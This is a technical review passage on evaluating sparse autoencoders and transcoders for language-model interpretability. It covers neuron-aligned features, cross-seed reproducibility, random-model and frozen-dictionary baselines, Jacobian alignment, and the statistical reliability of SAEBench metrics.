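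Across 13 published transcoders, neuron features made up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of the activity in late layers. The two sets of figures below use different thresholds and layers.

| Transcoder | Dictionary, cosine above 0.6, one layer | Activations, same layer | Dictionary, cosine above 0.7, second half of model | Activations, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 3.6% | 48% |
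| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 7.2% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 10.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 17.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 32,000 latents | 39.4% | 64.9% | 31.1% | 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer | 13.0% | 38.0% | 7.2% | 25% |

The first two columns of figures are for a single layer two-thirds of the way through each model. Neuron features account for so much of the activity because, on average, they are active more than ten times as often as other latents.

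Shabalin and Piotrowski write that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers. With the 0.7 threshold, the share ranges from 14% to 59% across the 13 transcoders and is over half in seven of them. The looser threshold also counts some neurons many times. In Gemma 3 27B, it gives about 97,000 neuron features, although the layer has only 43,008 neurons after splitting by sign. The rise with model size in the Gemma family occurs partly because the larger models have more neurons but their transcoders have the same number of latents.

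Neuron features are usually less common in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, they account for 22% of activations in the first half of the model, compared with 53% in the second.

In the other direction, most neurons have a matching latent if the dictionary is wide enough. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, 78% of neurons had a decoder match of at least 0.7, ignoring sign, in a TopK transcoder with 32,000 latents. This rose to 93% with 256,000 latents and was no higher with a million. Ye and colleagues' narrower dictionary and signed search may therefore partly explain why they found many unaligned neurons, although their model and layer were also different.

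### Training again with another seed

If a latent reflects something definite in the model, a second training run should find it too. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose matched them across each pair of SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

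Two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different random seeds, each with about 32,000 latents, shared only 42% of their latents. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. With nine seeds on Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap between seeds was lower for TopK SAEs than for ReLU SAEs, even at the same sparsity. It was also lower for wider dictionaries, and it increased with longer training.

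Latents that appeared in only one run had lower description scores on average, but some were easy to describe. One of these responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description had a detection score of 0.865, but its closest match in the other run had an alignment of only 0.10. A good description is therefore poor evidence that another run would find the same latent.

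Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with pairs of TopK transcoders at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B.

| Latents in dictionary | Found in both runs | Neuron features | Neuron features found in both runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 |

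About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every width, and they made up most of the recurring latents in every dictionary except the widest. A dictionary about 30 times wider had only slightly more than twice as many recurring latents.

JumpReLU transcoders gave very different results. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 latents recurred across seeds, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so more than 80% of the recurring latents matched no single neuron. The paper's claim that only neuron features recur is therefore too strong, and Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they cannot explain this large group. The exception matters because Gemma Scope's transcoders also use JumpReLU.

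Failing to recur doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless either. Suppose one SAE describes a three-dimensional region of activation space with latents along the three axes, and another uses these directions:

(2, 2, −1)/3, (−1, 2, 2)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3

These are also orthogonal and cover exactly the same region. But each has a cosine of at most 0.67 with any axis, so none of the latents would count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

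Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in 96 TopK SAEs trained on layer 7 of GPT-2 (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*). For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 that contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. This share averaged about 0.75, but most latents recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable latents differed from run to run, but together they covered similar regions of the space. Some of this overlap is expected, because the regions had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space, and two random regions of that size also overlap a lot.

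Unstable latents also contributed less to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted groups of stable latents and groups of unstable ones, making the unstable groups four times as large because unstable latents are active less often. Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage. Most unstable latents responded to surface patterns such as word fragments. The abstract of a workshop version of *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* proposes cross-seed stability as a practical filter for faithfulness. This filter would remove many latents that have little effect, but it could also remove a real region that different runs divide differently.

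Matching by weights may not be the best way to identify features that play the same role in different SAEs. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested whether the effect of deleting a feature carried over to SAEs trained with other seeds. In vision models, the features that passed this test usually reconstructed more variance than an equal number chosen for their high cosine similarity.

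### Comparing agreement with chance

A cosine has to be compared with what random dictionaries would produce. With thousands of candidates, even a random direction has a best-match cosine well above zero, and this chance level depends on the number of dimensions and the size of the dictionary. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu derived it from the expected maximum cosine between random unit vectors. The formula agreed with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03%.

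Liu then trained SAEs on a small transformer with 128 dimensions that performed arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20, when agreement between seeds was still no better than chance. For TopK SAEs, the average best cosine kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levelled off at 0.73, which was 2.44 times the random level. The random level in this small model was therefore about 0.30, whereas a cosine of 0.30 is far above chance in Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, agreement reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the random level with enough training.

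An early reading can also overstate agreement. When Liu reset dead latents during training, agreement jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level reached without resetting. The brief jump came from the resetting procedure, not from what the SAEs had learned.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows that when training had little compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity remained within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but agreement in when latents were active and what they did took longer to improve. The paper recommends reporting reconstruction, decoder matches relative to chance, agreement of activations on new text, and a test of downstream effects or known features. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) also argue, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize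 Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, that consistency between runs should be a standard part of evaluation.

All these comparisons require independent seeds. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of Gemma Scope that every SAE in the original collection started from the same seed. Two of those SAEs could therefore have similar latents partly because they started with the same weights.

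### Latents that stay near their starting point

A shared starting point matters most if training doesn't move latents far from it. Shabalin and Piotrowski saved the random initial weights of two TopK transcoders with 262,000 latents and compared them with the weights after 15,000 training steps. The median cosine similarity between the initial and trained encoders was close to zero for neuron features and 0.48 for other latents, many of which were above 0.8.

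They take this as evidence that the other latents are somewhat arbitrary. The partly frozen dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* also show that latents can score well while staying near their random start. But the result depends on the training method. In a JumpReLU transcoder with the same initial scale, most live latents moved far from their start, whether or not they matched a neuron.

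The leftover random component also makes it harder for a latent to qualify as a neuron feature. Suppose its encoder still has a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction, and that direction is at right angles to a neuron's effective encoder. Its cosine with the neuron cannot then exceed

√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6

The latent would fail the 0.7 test even if everything it had learned came from that one neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that, for this reason, their definition is not robust.

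### Comparing responses to small changes

A more direct test of whether a transcoder computes like the layer is to compare how their outputs change when the input changes slightly. The Jacobian is the matrix of these sensitivities. Its entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output coordinate i with respect to input coordinate j. For a transcoder, the Jacobian on a given token is

J_T = sum over active latents of d eᵀ

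where d is a latent's decoder direction and e is its encoder direction. The product d eᵀ is a matrix that responds to changes along e and writes along d. The layer's own Jacobian is a similar sum over neurons, with each value vector multiplied by the gradient of that neuron's activation.

Jacobian alignment is the cosine between the two matrices, treating each as one long list of numbers:

alignment = (sum over i, j of AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

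At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment between the layer and the full Gemma Scope transcoder was about 0.3. Keeping only the neuron features gave the same value, while keeping only the other latents gave about 0.05. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of the six Gemma Scope transcoders they tested, pruned neurons scored 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoders at equal L0.

This measure might seem to favour latents that copy single neurons, since the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. But a real combination can score just as well. Suppose two neurons are active together, with orthogonal input directions e₁ and e₂ and orthogonal output directions v₁ and v₂, all of length 1. The layer's Jacobian is

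v₁e₁ᵀ + v₂e₂ᵀ

A latent that copies the first neuron has an alignment of 0.71 with this matrix, and so does a latent that combines both neurons equally, with the Jacobian (v₁ + v₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ / 2. The value of 0.05 is therefore good evidence that the other latents, taken together, reproduce the layer's response to small changes poorly.

This check gives weaker evidence about large changes, such as deleting a concept, than about small ones. The Jacobian of a JumpReLU transcoder also doesn't account for latents that a change would switch on or off. Shabalin and Piotrowski list the restriction to small changes as a limitation, and they separate neuron features from other latents only in JumpReLU transcoders.

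The number of transcoder features that match neurons can depend heavily on how training starts, with little change in how faithfully the transcoder imitates the layer. Starting encoders near neuron directions instead of random ones raised the share of encoders with a cosine above 0.5 to some neuron from 11% to 92%. In a comparison of TopK transcoders with k = 32, however, this initialisation raised Jacobian alignment only from 0.225 to 0.238.

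### When an unmatched latent combines several neurons

Some latents that match no single neuron seem to be combinations of a few neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined layer 22. Three relevant neurons were active, but none was specific to "red". One also responded to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted".

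One of Ye and colleagues' TopK transcoders had two latents that were not neuron features and activated most strongly on the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' value vectors reproduced the first latent's decoder with a cosine of 0.85, against 0.73 for the best single neuron. For the second latent, the cosines were 0.78 and 0.58. The latents were therefore a cleaner description of what several neurons were doing together. This is evidence for Ye and colleagues' first reading, but it comes from one prompt, and the four neurons leave 28% of the first decoder's squared length unexplained and 39% of the second's.

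The arithmetic example tests causal effects. Feucht and colleagues (2026) had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which write to a small subspace of the layer's output. In a published transcoder with 131,000 latents, Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 that write to the same subspace. Of these, 63 had a decoder cosine above 0.7 with one of the neurons, while the other 24 were less aligned and had low encoder similarity. Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted the latents' contributions from the layer's output and measured accuracy on addition.

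| Contributions removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 latents | 30.6% |
| The 63 well-aligned latents | 75.2% |
| The other 24 latents | No noticeable change |

The main text attributes the fall from 94.3% to 30.6% to neuron features, but the appendix shows that it came from removing all 87 latents. Shabalin and Piotrowski dismiss the 24 less aligned latents as artifacts of incomplete training because removing them alone had no noticeable effect. But removing them along with the other 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 may provide a backup signal that matters only once the main one is gone. This is a strong reason not to dismiss latents just because they don't match a neuron or have no effect when removed alone.

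A simpler experiment shows that training can fail to copy neurons even when an exact copy is possible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a new feed-forward layer to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B, with the same design and number of neurons. Only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match above 0.7 in the new layer. In a layer a quarter as wide, about 9% of the original neurons had a match under a looser threshold. Another 7% had no close match in the weights, but the new layer's output still largely separated the tokens that strongly activated them from other tokens. The activity of one neuron, which responded to opening brackets, was reproduced mainly by several punctuation neurons that each pointed in a different direction.

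A close match doesn't prove a causal role either. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found that some features an SAE had recovered with a cosine of about 1 had no causal effect. Such features made up 9% of the recovered features in an excellent SAE and up to 77% in a degraded one. Both matched and unmatched latents therefore need intervention tests, and the arithmetic result is a reason to delete latents in groups as well as one at a time.

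## What random features score

A benchmark score, like a cosine between two directions, has to be compared with a chance level. A score of 0.87 is well above the 0.5 that guessing earns in most of the tests described so far, but features can beat guessing without reflecting anything the model has learned. This can happen because the same words recur throughout any large body of text, and a search through 70,000 latents will find a few that match almost any concept by chance. The score that random features earn on the same test is therefore a more useful baseline.

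Researchers have measured this floor with two kinds of control. In a random-model control, they randomise the language model's weights and train an ordinary SAE on its activations, so the resulting score cannot come from the model's training. In a frozen-dictionary control, they keep the trained language model but fix part of the SAE at random values, which shows how much of the score depends on training the SAE.

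### Randomising the language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) used random-model controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Their paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, was published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of five versions of each model. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input.

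| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Original | Original |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained ones | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | Original | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | New random vector every time a token occurs | Original |

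Re-randomising preserves each matrix's overall scale but nothing about how its entries are arranged. The version that excludes embeddings also keeps the original output matrix, which converts the final vector into token scores.

The TopK SAEs were 64 times as wide as the residual stream, with 32 active latents per token. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and then served as the judge in a fuzzing test. On Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained model and the three randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The randomised versions' explained variance also tended to be closer to the trained model's than to the control's. Heap and colleagues found similar patterns when they trained SAEs on ten times as much text and when they varied width and sparsity, but they ran each check on only one or two of the models.

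The overlap could still hide small differences. The 16 trained latents with printed scores range from 0.63 to 0.99. With that spread, sampling alone could easily make two samples of 100 latents differ by 0.03.

The random baseline also varies with the model and the data. Random versions of smaller models such as Pythia-70M scored relatively low, and the gap between random and trained models narrowed as the models grew. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that description scores clearly separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because many concepts are already sparse in text. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, while a useful chess concept such as a knight fork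 need not be.

Some metrics cannot have a random-model baseline. Loss recovered is meaningless for a random model, which predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with a reconstruction makes little difference. RAVEL and unlearning cannot have this baseline either, because they need a model that can answer questions.

### Why random weights leave something to describe

The noise control suggests why the randomised versions score well. It scores near chance despite keeping all the trained weights after the embeddings, but it lacks the fixed vector that the randomised versions have for each token. In those versions, the vector stays in the residual stream through the later layers, mixed with random functions of itself and of earlier tokens. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for one particular token, and a description such as 'the word "papers"' is easy to write and check.

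The example latents fit this account, since each was active on a particular token regardless of its meaning. One from layer 12 of the step-0 model was active on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. One from a re-randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark".

Other structure in the input can survive too. Suppose that an input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set:

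x = Dz + ε

The columns of D are the directions, z is a long vector with few nonzero entries, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying x by W changes the directions from D to WD but leaves the sparse vector z the same. An SAE trained on Wx may therefore still find latents that are active when the entries of z are nonzero.

A transformer also has nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data and published word vectors through small random feed-forward networks. The outputs were fairly sparse even when the inputs were Gaussian noise. Passing through the random network made both the word vectors and a noise version of them easier to reconstruct sparsely. So random networks may add sparse structure as well as preserve it. Heap and colleagues did not establish which effect matters more in a full transformer.

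### How abstract a feature is

To detect what the average description score misses, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens. For each distinct token t in the excerpts that activate the latent most, let p(t) be that token's share of the latent's total activation. The entropy is

H = −sum over t of p(t) log p(t)

A latent that is active on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

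Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models, but in randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. On Pythia-6.9B, randomised latents with higher entropy usually had worse description scores. The trained model also had latents with both high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens but could still be captured by one description. These latents are the best evidence in the study that some SAE features reflect what the model learned, but average scores do not reveal them.

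Entropy is only a rough measure of abstraction. The noise control had high entropy because its latents responded to unrelated tokens. A latent that detects "bank" only when it means a riverbank would have an entropy of 0, even though its activation depends on context. Entropy is therefore most useful alongside the description score. For example, trained and random latents can be compared within the same range of entropy.

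Averaging can put a trained model at a disadvantage, because abstract features are harder to describe. One trained latent in layer 28 was active on part of "Procter" in excerpts about Procter & Gamble. The explainer described it as short character sequences that look like word fragments, and it scored 0.71. A trained latent in layer 0 scored 0.96 when described as words that begin with "Re" and suggest repetition or return. Its example texts contained surnames such as "Kreiger", so the description matched some of the letters but not the supposed meaning.

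### Randomising the dictionary

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* describes three frozen-dictionary controls:

- In the frozen decoder, each latent's direction is random and fixed, while the encoder learns when the latent should be active.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start. The encoder again learns freely.
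- In the frozen encoder, the input weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The researchers trained these controls and ordinary SAEs on the same activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. Their main result is that the controls matched fully trained SAEs on descriptions (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing with one latent (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). The figures below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

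| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The headline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score from the soft-frozen decoder. The soft-frozen decoder's description score is 0.88 in the main text but 0.87 in the abstract. In the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had a description score above 0.7.

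These differences matter because the metrics depend on different parts of the SAE. Description and probing tests use only the latents' activations, which come from the encoder. An SAE with a frozen decoder still has a fully trained encoder, so it is a weak control for these tests. The frozen encoder is the stricter control, and it did clearly worse. In causal editing, the decoder's directions determine what the edit writes into the model, so the frozen decoder is the stricter control. It scored 0.554, not far above the 0.50 that an edit with no effect would score.

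The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Its directions can have the form

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, both of length 1. If u is a direction that the model uses, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with it. The researchers calculate that an arbitrary feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any starting direction. This rules out an exact match for practically every feature, but leaves room for a substantial partial one.

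They chose 0.8 after observing that a JumpReLU SAE's directions stayed close to their starting points early in training. After 10% of the training steps, the SAE's explained variance was already 0.82, compared with a final 0.86. This shows that an SAE can reconstruct well without large changes in direction, but the directions may still move later in training. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's JumpReLU transcoder, most live latents had moved far from their starting points by the end of training.

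The results at other layers add little evidence about editing. Fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, so the test could hardly have distinguished them from the controls.

### Good reconstruction with most features missing

The same paper also tests SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions. On average, 20 directions are active in each sample. The SAEs' settings match the data, with 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. A true direction counts as recovered if a latent has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

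In the more realistic version of the data, some directions are active far more often than others. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

The SAEs explained much of the variance despite recovering few of the directions because they mainly recovered the most common ones. In this test, the most common 9% of directions account for about 59% of all activations. The rarest directions are active only about once in 300,000 samples, so missing them hardly affects the reconstruction error. The low recovery rate is still a serious problem for someone who needs rare features, such as signs of an unusual but dangerous behaviour.

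Frequency does not explain every failure. In a simpler version of the data, where all 3,200 directions were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs recovered only three of them, despite explaining 67% of the variance. TopK recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find the directions, but most of the designs learned a different way to reconstruct it.

The artificial task is difficult in ways that may not apply to language models. With 20 active directions in 100 dimensions, a reading along one of them picks up interference from the other 19, typically about 0.4 times the size of that direction's own signal. The directions are also active independently, unlike most concepts in text. The researchers argue that adding realistic correlations would be unlikely to help SAEs.

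### Do SAEs learn little, or are the metrics too weak?

The two versions of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* draw different conclusions from the same three headline comparisons. The February 2026 preprint concludes that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms, while the ICML 2026 version concludes that current metrics are insufficient to certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The ICML version also limits the claim about artificial data to three of the four SAE designs, where the preprint applied it to SAEs in general. The preprint discussed the exception, TopK, in an appendix and called it an artifact of the simplified setting because frozen TopK SAEs also scored well on Gemma.

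Even the preprint states that its results are not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm, and a summary posted with it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, attributes them to weak metrics. Heap and colleagues are similarly cautious, claiming only that average description scores cannot show whether SAEs capture anything beyond what a random model contains.

The narrower conclusion has better support. If training an SAE achieved little, the stricter controls should have matched the trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, but they scored lower on both probing and editing. When a partly random dictionary matches a trained one, the test may simply be too easy to pass. For example, RAVEL's trained mask can combine any number of latents, which could compensate for directions that are only partly right. The researchers suggest that probing scores are high because some of the many latents match a concept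 by chance. This wouldn't explain the description scores, which they measured on randomly selected latents. The trained encoder is a more likely reason for the soft-frozen decoder's high description score.

The metrics partly distinguish trained features from random ones, but random features may still get most of the raw score that trained features get.

### Restating a score as a margin

A researcher can make the floor visible by reporting two numbers with each score:

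margin = trained score − control score

share = (control score − chance) / (trained score − chance)

The share is the fraction of the trained SAE's above-chance score that the control also earns. Applied to the same BatchTopK SAEs, with chance at 0.50, the two formulas give:

| Test | Trained | Control | Control score | Margin | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 0.90 | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.88 | 0.02 | 95% |
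| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | Frozen decoder | 0.692 | 0.029 | 87% |
| Probing, one latent | 0.721 | Frozen encoder | 0.638 | 0.083 | 62% |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | −0.008 | 104% |
| Causal editing | 0.720 | Frozen decoder | 0.554 | 0.166 | 25% |

On causal editing, the trained SAE's margin is −0.008 over the soft-frozen decoder and 0.166 over the frozen decoder, so a margin means little without the name of its control. It also needs an estimate of its spread. The reported standard deviations are 0.049 for the trained SAE and 0.038 for the soft-frozen decoder. If the two scores vary independently, their difference has a standard deviation of about 0.06, so the margin of −0.008 is negligible. The margin of 0.166 is about three times its own standard deviation.

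A revised version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three controls with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using several seeds where feasible, and interpreting the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each metric. Training one SAE took about 12 hours on one data-centre GPU, so adding the three controls roughly quadruples the training compute.

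Neurons and learned features need separate random baselines, since a wider dictionary has more chances to match a concept by accident. Suppose neurons score 0.80 on a probing test against a random baseline of 0.70, while learned features score 0.85 against a baseline of 0.80. The learned features score higher, but the neurons beat their baseline by 0.10, twice the learned features' margin.

The random-model control can be applied to neurons unchanged, because a re-randomised model has neurons too. Ye and colleagues included random-model rows in their comparison, which a later section examines. Frozen dictionaries have no exact equivalent for neurons, because neurons involve no second network to freeze. The closest equivalent might be to apply a random rotation to the trained model's hidden vector and keep the k largest coordinates. If these coordinates scored as well as the top-k neurons,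 the neurons' score would not be evidence that individual neurons are special.

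## How repeatable and valid the metrics are, and where they disagree

A margin over a random control is informative only if it exceeds the score's run-to-run variation. In May 2026, David Chanin's paper *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured this variation for SAEBench and tested whether its scores track SAE quality. The paper covers six metrics: sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability, RAVEL, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). Chanin advises against using SCR and TPP at all, and found the others noisier or less discriminating than researchers had assumed.

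### Scoring the same SAE five times

Chanin ran each metric five times on one published SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed between runs, so any spread in the scores is noise in the metric.

| Metric | Average score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
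| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, cause score alone | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

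The last column is the gap that two single runs must show before they count as evidence that two SAEs differ. If one run has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two independent runs has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of σ√2. With σ known exactly, 95% of the differences between two equally good SAEs would lie within 1.96 × σ√2, or 2.77σ. But five runs give only an estimate, s. Chanin allows for this with the t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which replaces 1.96 with 2.78:

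smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

For sae-probes with five latents, s is 0.002 and the threshold is 0.008.

On single-latent sparse probing, for example, the SAE in the table averaged 0.722, and a narrower SAE from the same collection, with about 16,000 latents, averaged 0.756. If a researcher had run each SAE once and found this gap of 0.034, it would have fallen just short of the 0.035 threshold.

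More runs settle the question. With S runs per SAE, the threshold becomes

smallest reliable difference = t × s × √(2/S)

where s now pools the spread of both sets of runs and t has 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. This works out at 2.27s for three runs and 1.46s for five. The paper states about 1.6s and 1.0s, which don't follow from its own formula and would make small differences look more reliable than they are. In the example, the two standard deviations are 0.009 and 0.004, so the pooled value is about 0.007 and the five-run threshold is 0.010. The gap of 0.034 is more than three times that, so the narrower SAE really does score higher. This is a result about two particular SAEs, however. It doesn't show that narrower SAEs in general do better, because training each one again with another seed could change its score too.

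The threshold limits false alarms but can still miss real differences. If two SAEs truly differ by exactly the threshold, single runs will show a large enough gap only about half the time. The threshold also applies to only one comparison at a time. Four SAEs make six pairs, so the chance that at least one equal pair appears to differ is well above 5%.

Noise also varies between SAEs. Chanin repeated the runs on three SAEs (the narrower Gemma one, one for GPT-2 Small and one for Llama-3.1-8B) and describes the standard deviations as varying up to about twofold, but the range is much wider for some settings. With 500 latents deleted, SCR's standard deviation was 0.007 on the Llama SAE and 0.060 on the GPT-2 one, which would put the threshold at 0.03 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Anyone with a close result should therefore measure the noise on their own features.

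TPP is noisy relative to its small scores. With 10 deletions, it averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so two SAEs would have to differ by more than that average to be told apart.

RAVEL's average varies much less than its two parts, cause and isolation. The parts had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the observed figure was 0.001. The parts must therefore move in opposite directions, probably because the trained mask is sometimes better at changing the target attribute and sometimes better at protecting the others. This makes the average safer for comparing SAEs, while the parts need several runs. The audit's appendix labels these scores differently, but its figures fit the definition from Karvonen and colleagues.

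### Scores that fall as an SAE trains

A repeatable metric can still respond to something other than quality. Chanin therefore trained four deliberately different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were BatchTopK SAEs and two were Matryoshka SAEs. Each had 32,768 latents, with 50 or 100 active.

As training continued, reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's average improved steadily for all four SAEs, but SCR and TPP often did not. With 10 deletions, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for one BatchTopK SAE and by 0.033 for the other. These trends amount to drops of about 0.09 and 0.05 between 100 million and 1.5 billion tokens, both larger than SCR's threshold of 0.031. TPP rose for all four SAEs with 10 deletions and fell for all four with 50, so whether training appeared to help depended on the number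 of deletions, which is an arbitrary setting.

The fall counts against these metrics because researchers use them to choose between SAEs. Someone who followed SCR would stop training early and keep an SAE that was worse on almost every other measure. The fall could reflect a real change in the SAEs, since more training might split a concept among more latents, and deleting 10 of them would then remove less of it. But both metrics also fell when 500 latents were deleted, where this explanation is less convincing because 500 latents should cover most of a split concept.

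Chanin overstates what the decline shows, though, in writing that it implies an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The trend analysis left out the untrained snapshot, and in a separate test with 10 deletions, an SAE with random weights scored about zero on both metrics.

To compare signal with noise, Chanin divided the spread of the four SAEs' average scores by the typical fluctuation from one snapshot to the next, after removing each SAE's overall trend. At a ratio of 1, picking the best SAE from one snapshot is little better than chance. The ratio was about 14 for mean squared reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, 2.6 for RAVEL's average and 1.8 for automated interpretability. SCR reached 3.5 to 3.9 with up to 20 deletions, so it separated these SAEs more consistently than two of the metrics Chanin recommends, though a consistent ranking can still be wrong.

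### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers more often compare small variations on one design. Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested subsets of latents, from one to four, the training loss used at each step. Each variant had three training runs with different seeds and nine usable snapshots per run. The variance of a score then has three sources: differences between variants, between training seeds and between snapshots. The share that matters is

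variant share = V_variant / (V_variant + V_seed + V_snapshot)

| Metric | Variant | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, average of cause and isolation | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

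Only seven of the 34 scores had a variant share above 20%, a level that pure noise reached in fewer than one in 1,000 simulations. Three of the seven measure reconstruction in closely related ways, and a fourth is the share of live latents. The other three are sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's average.

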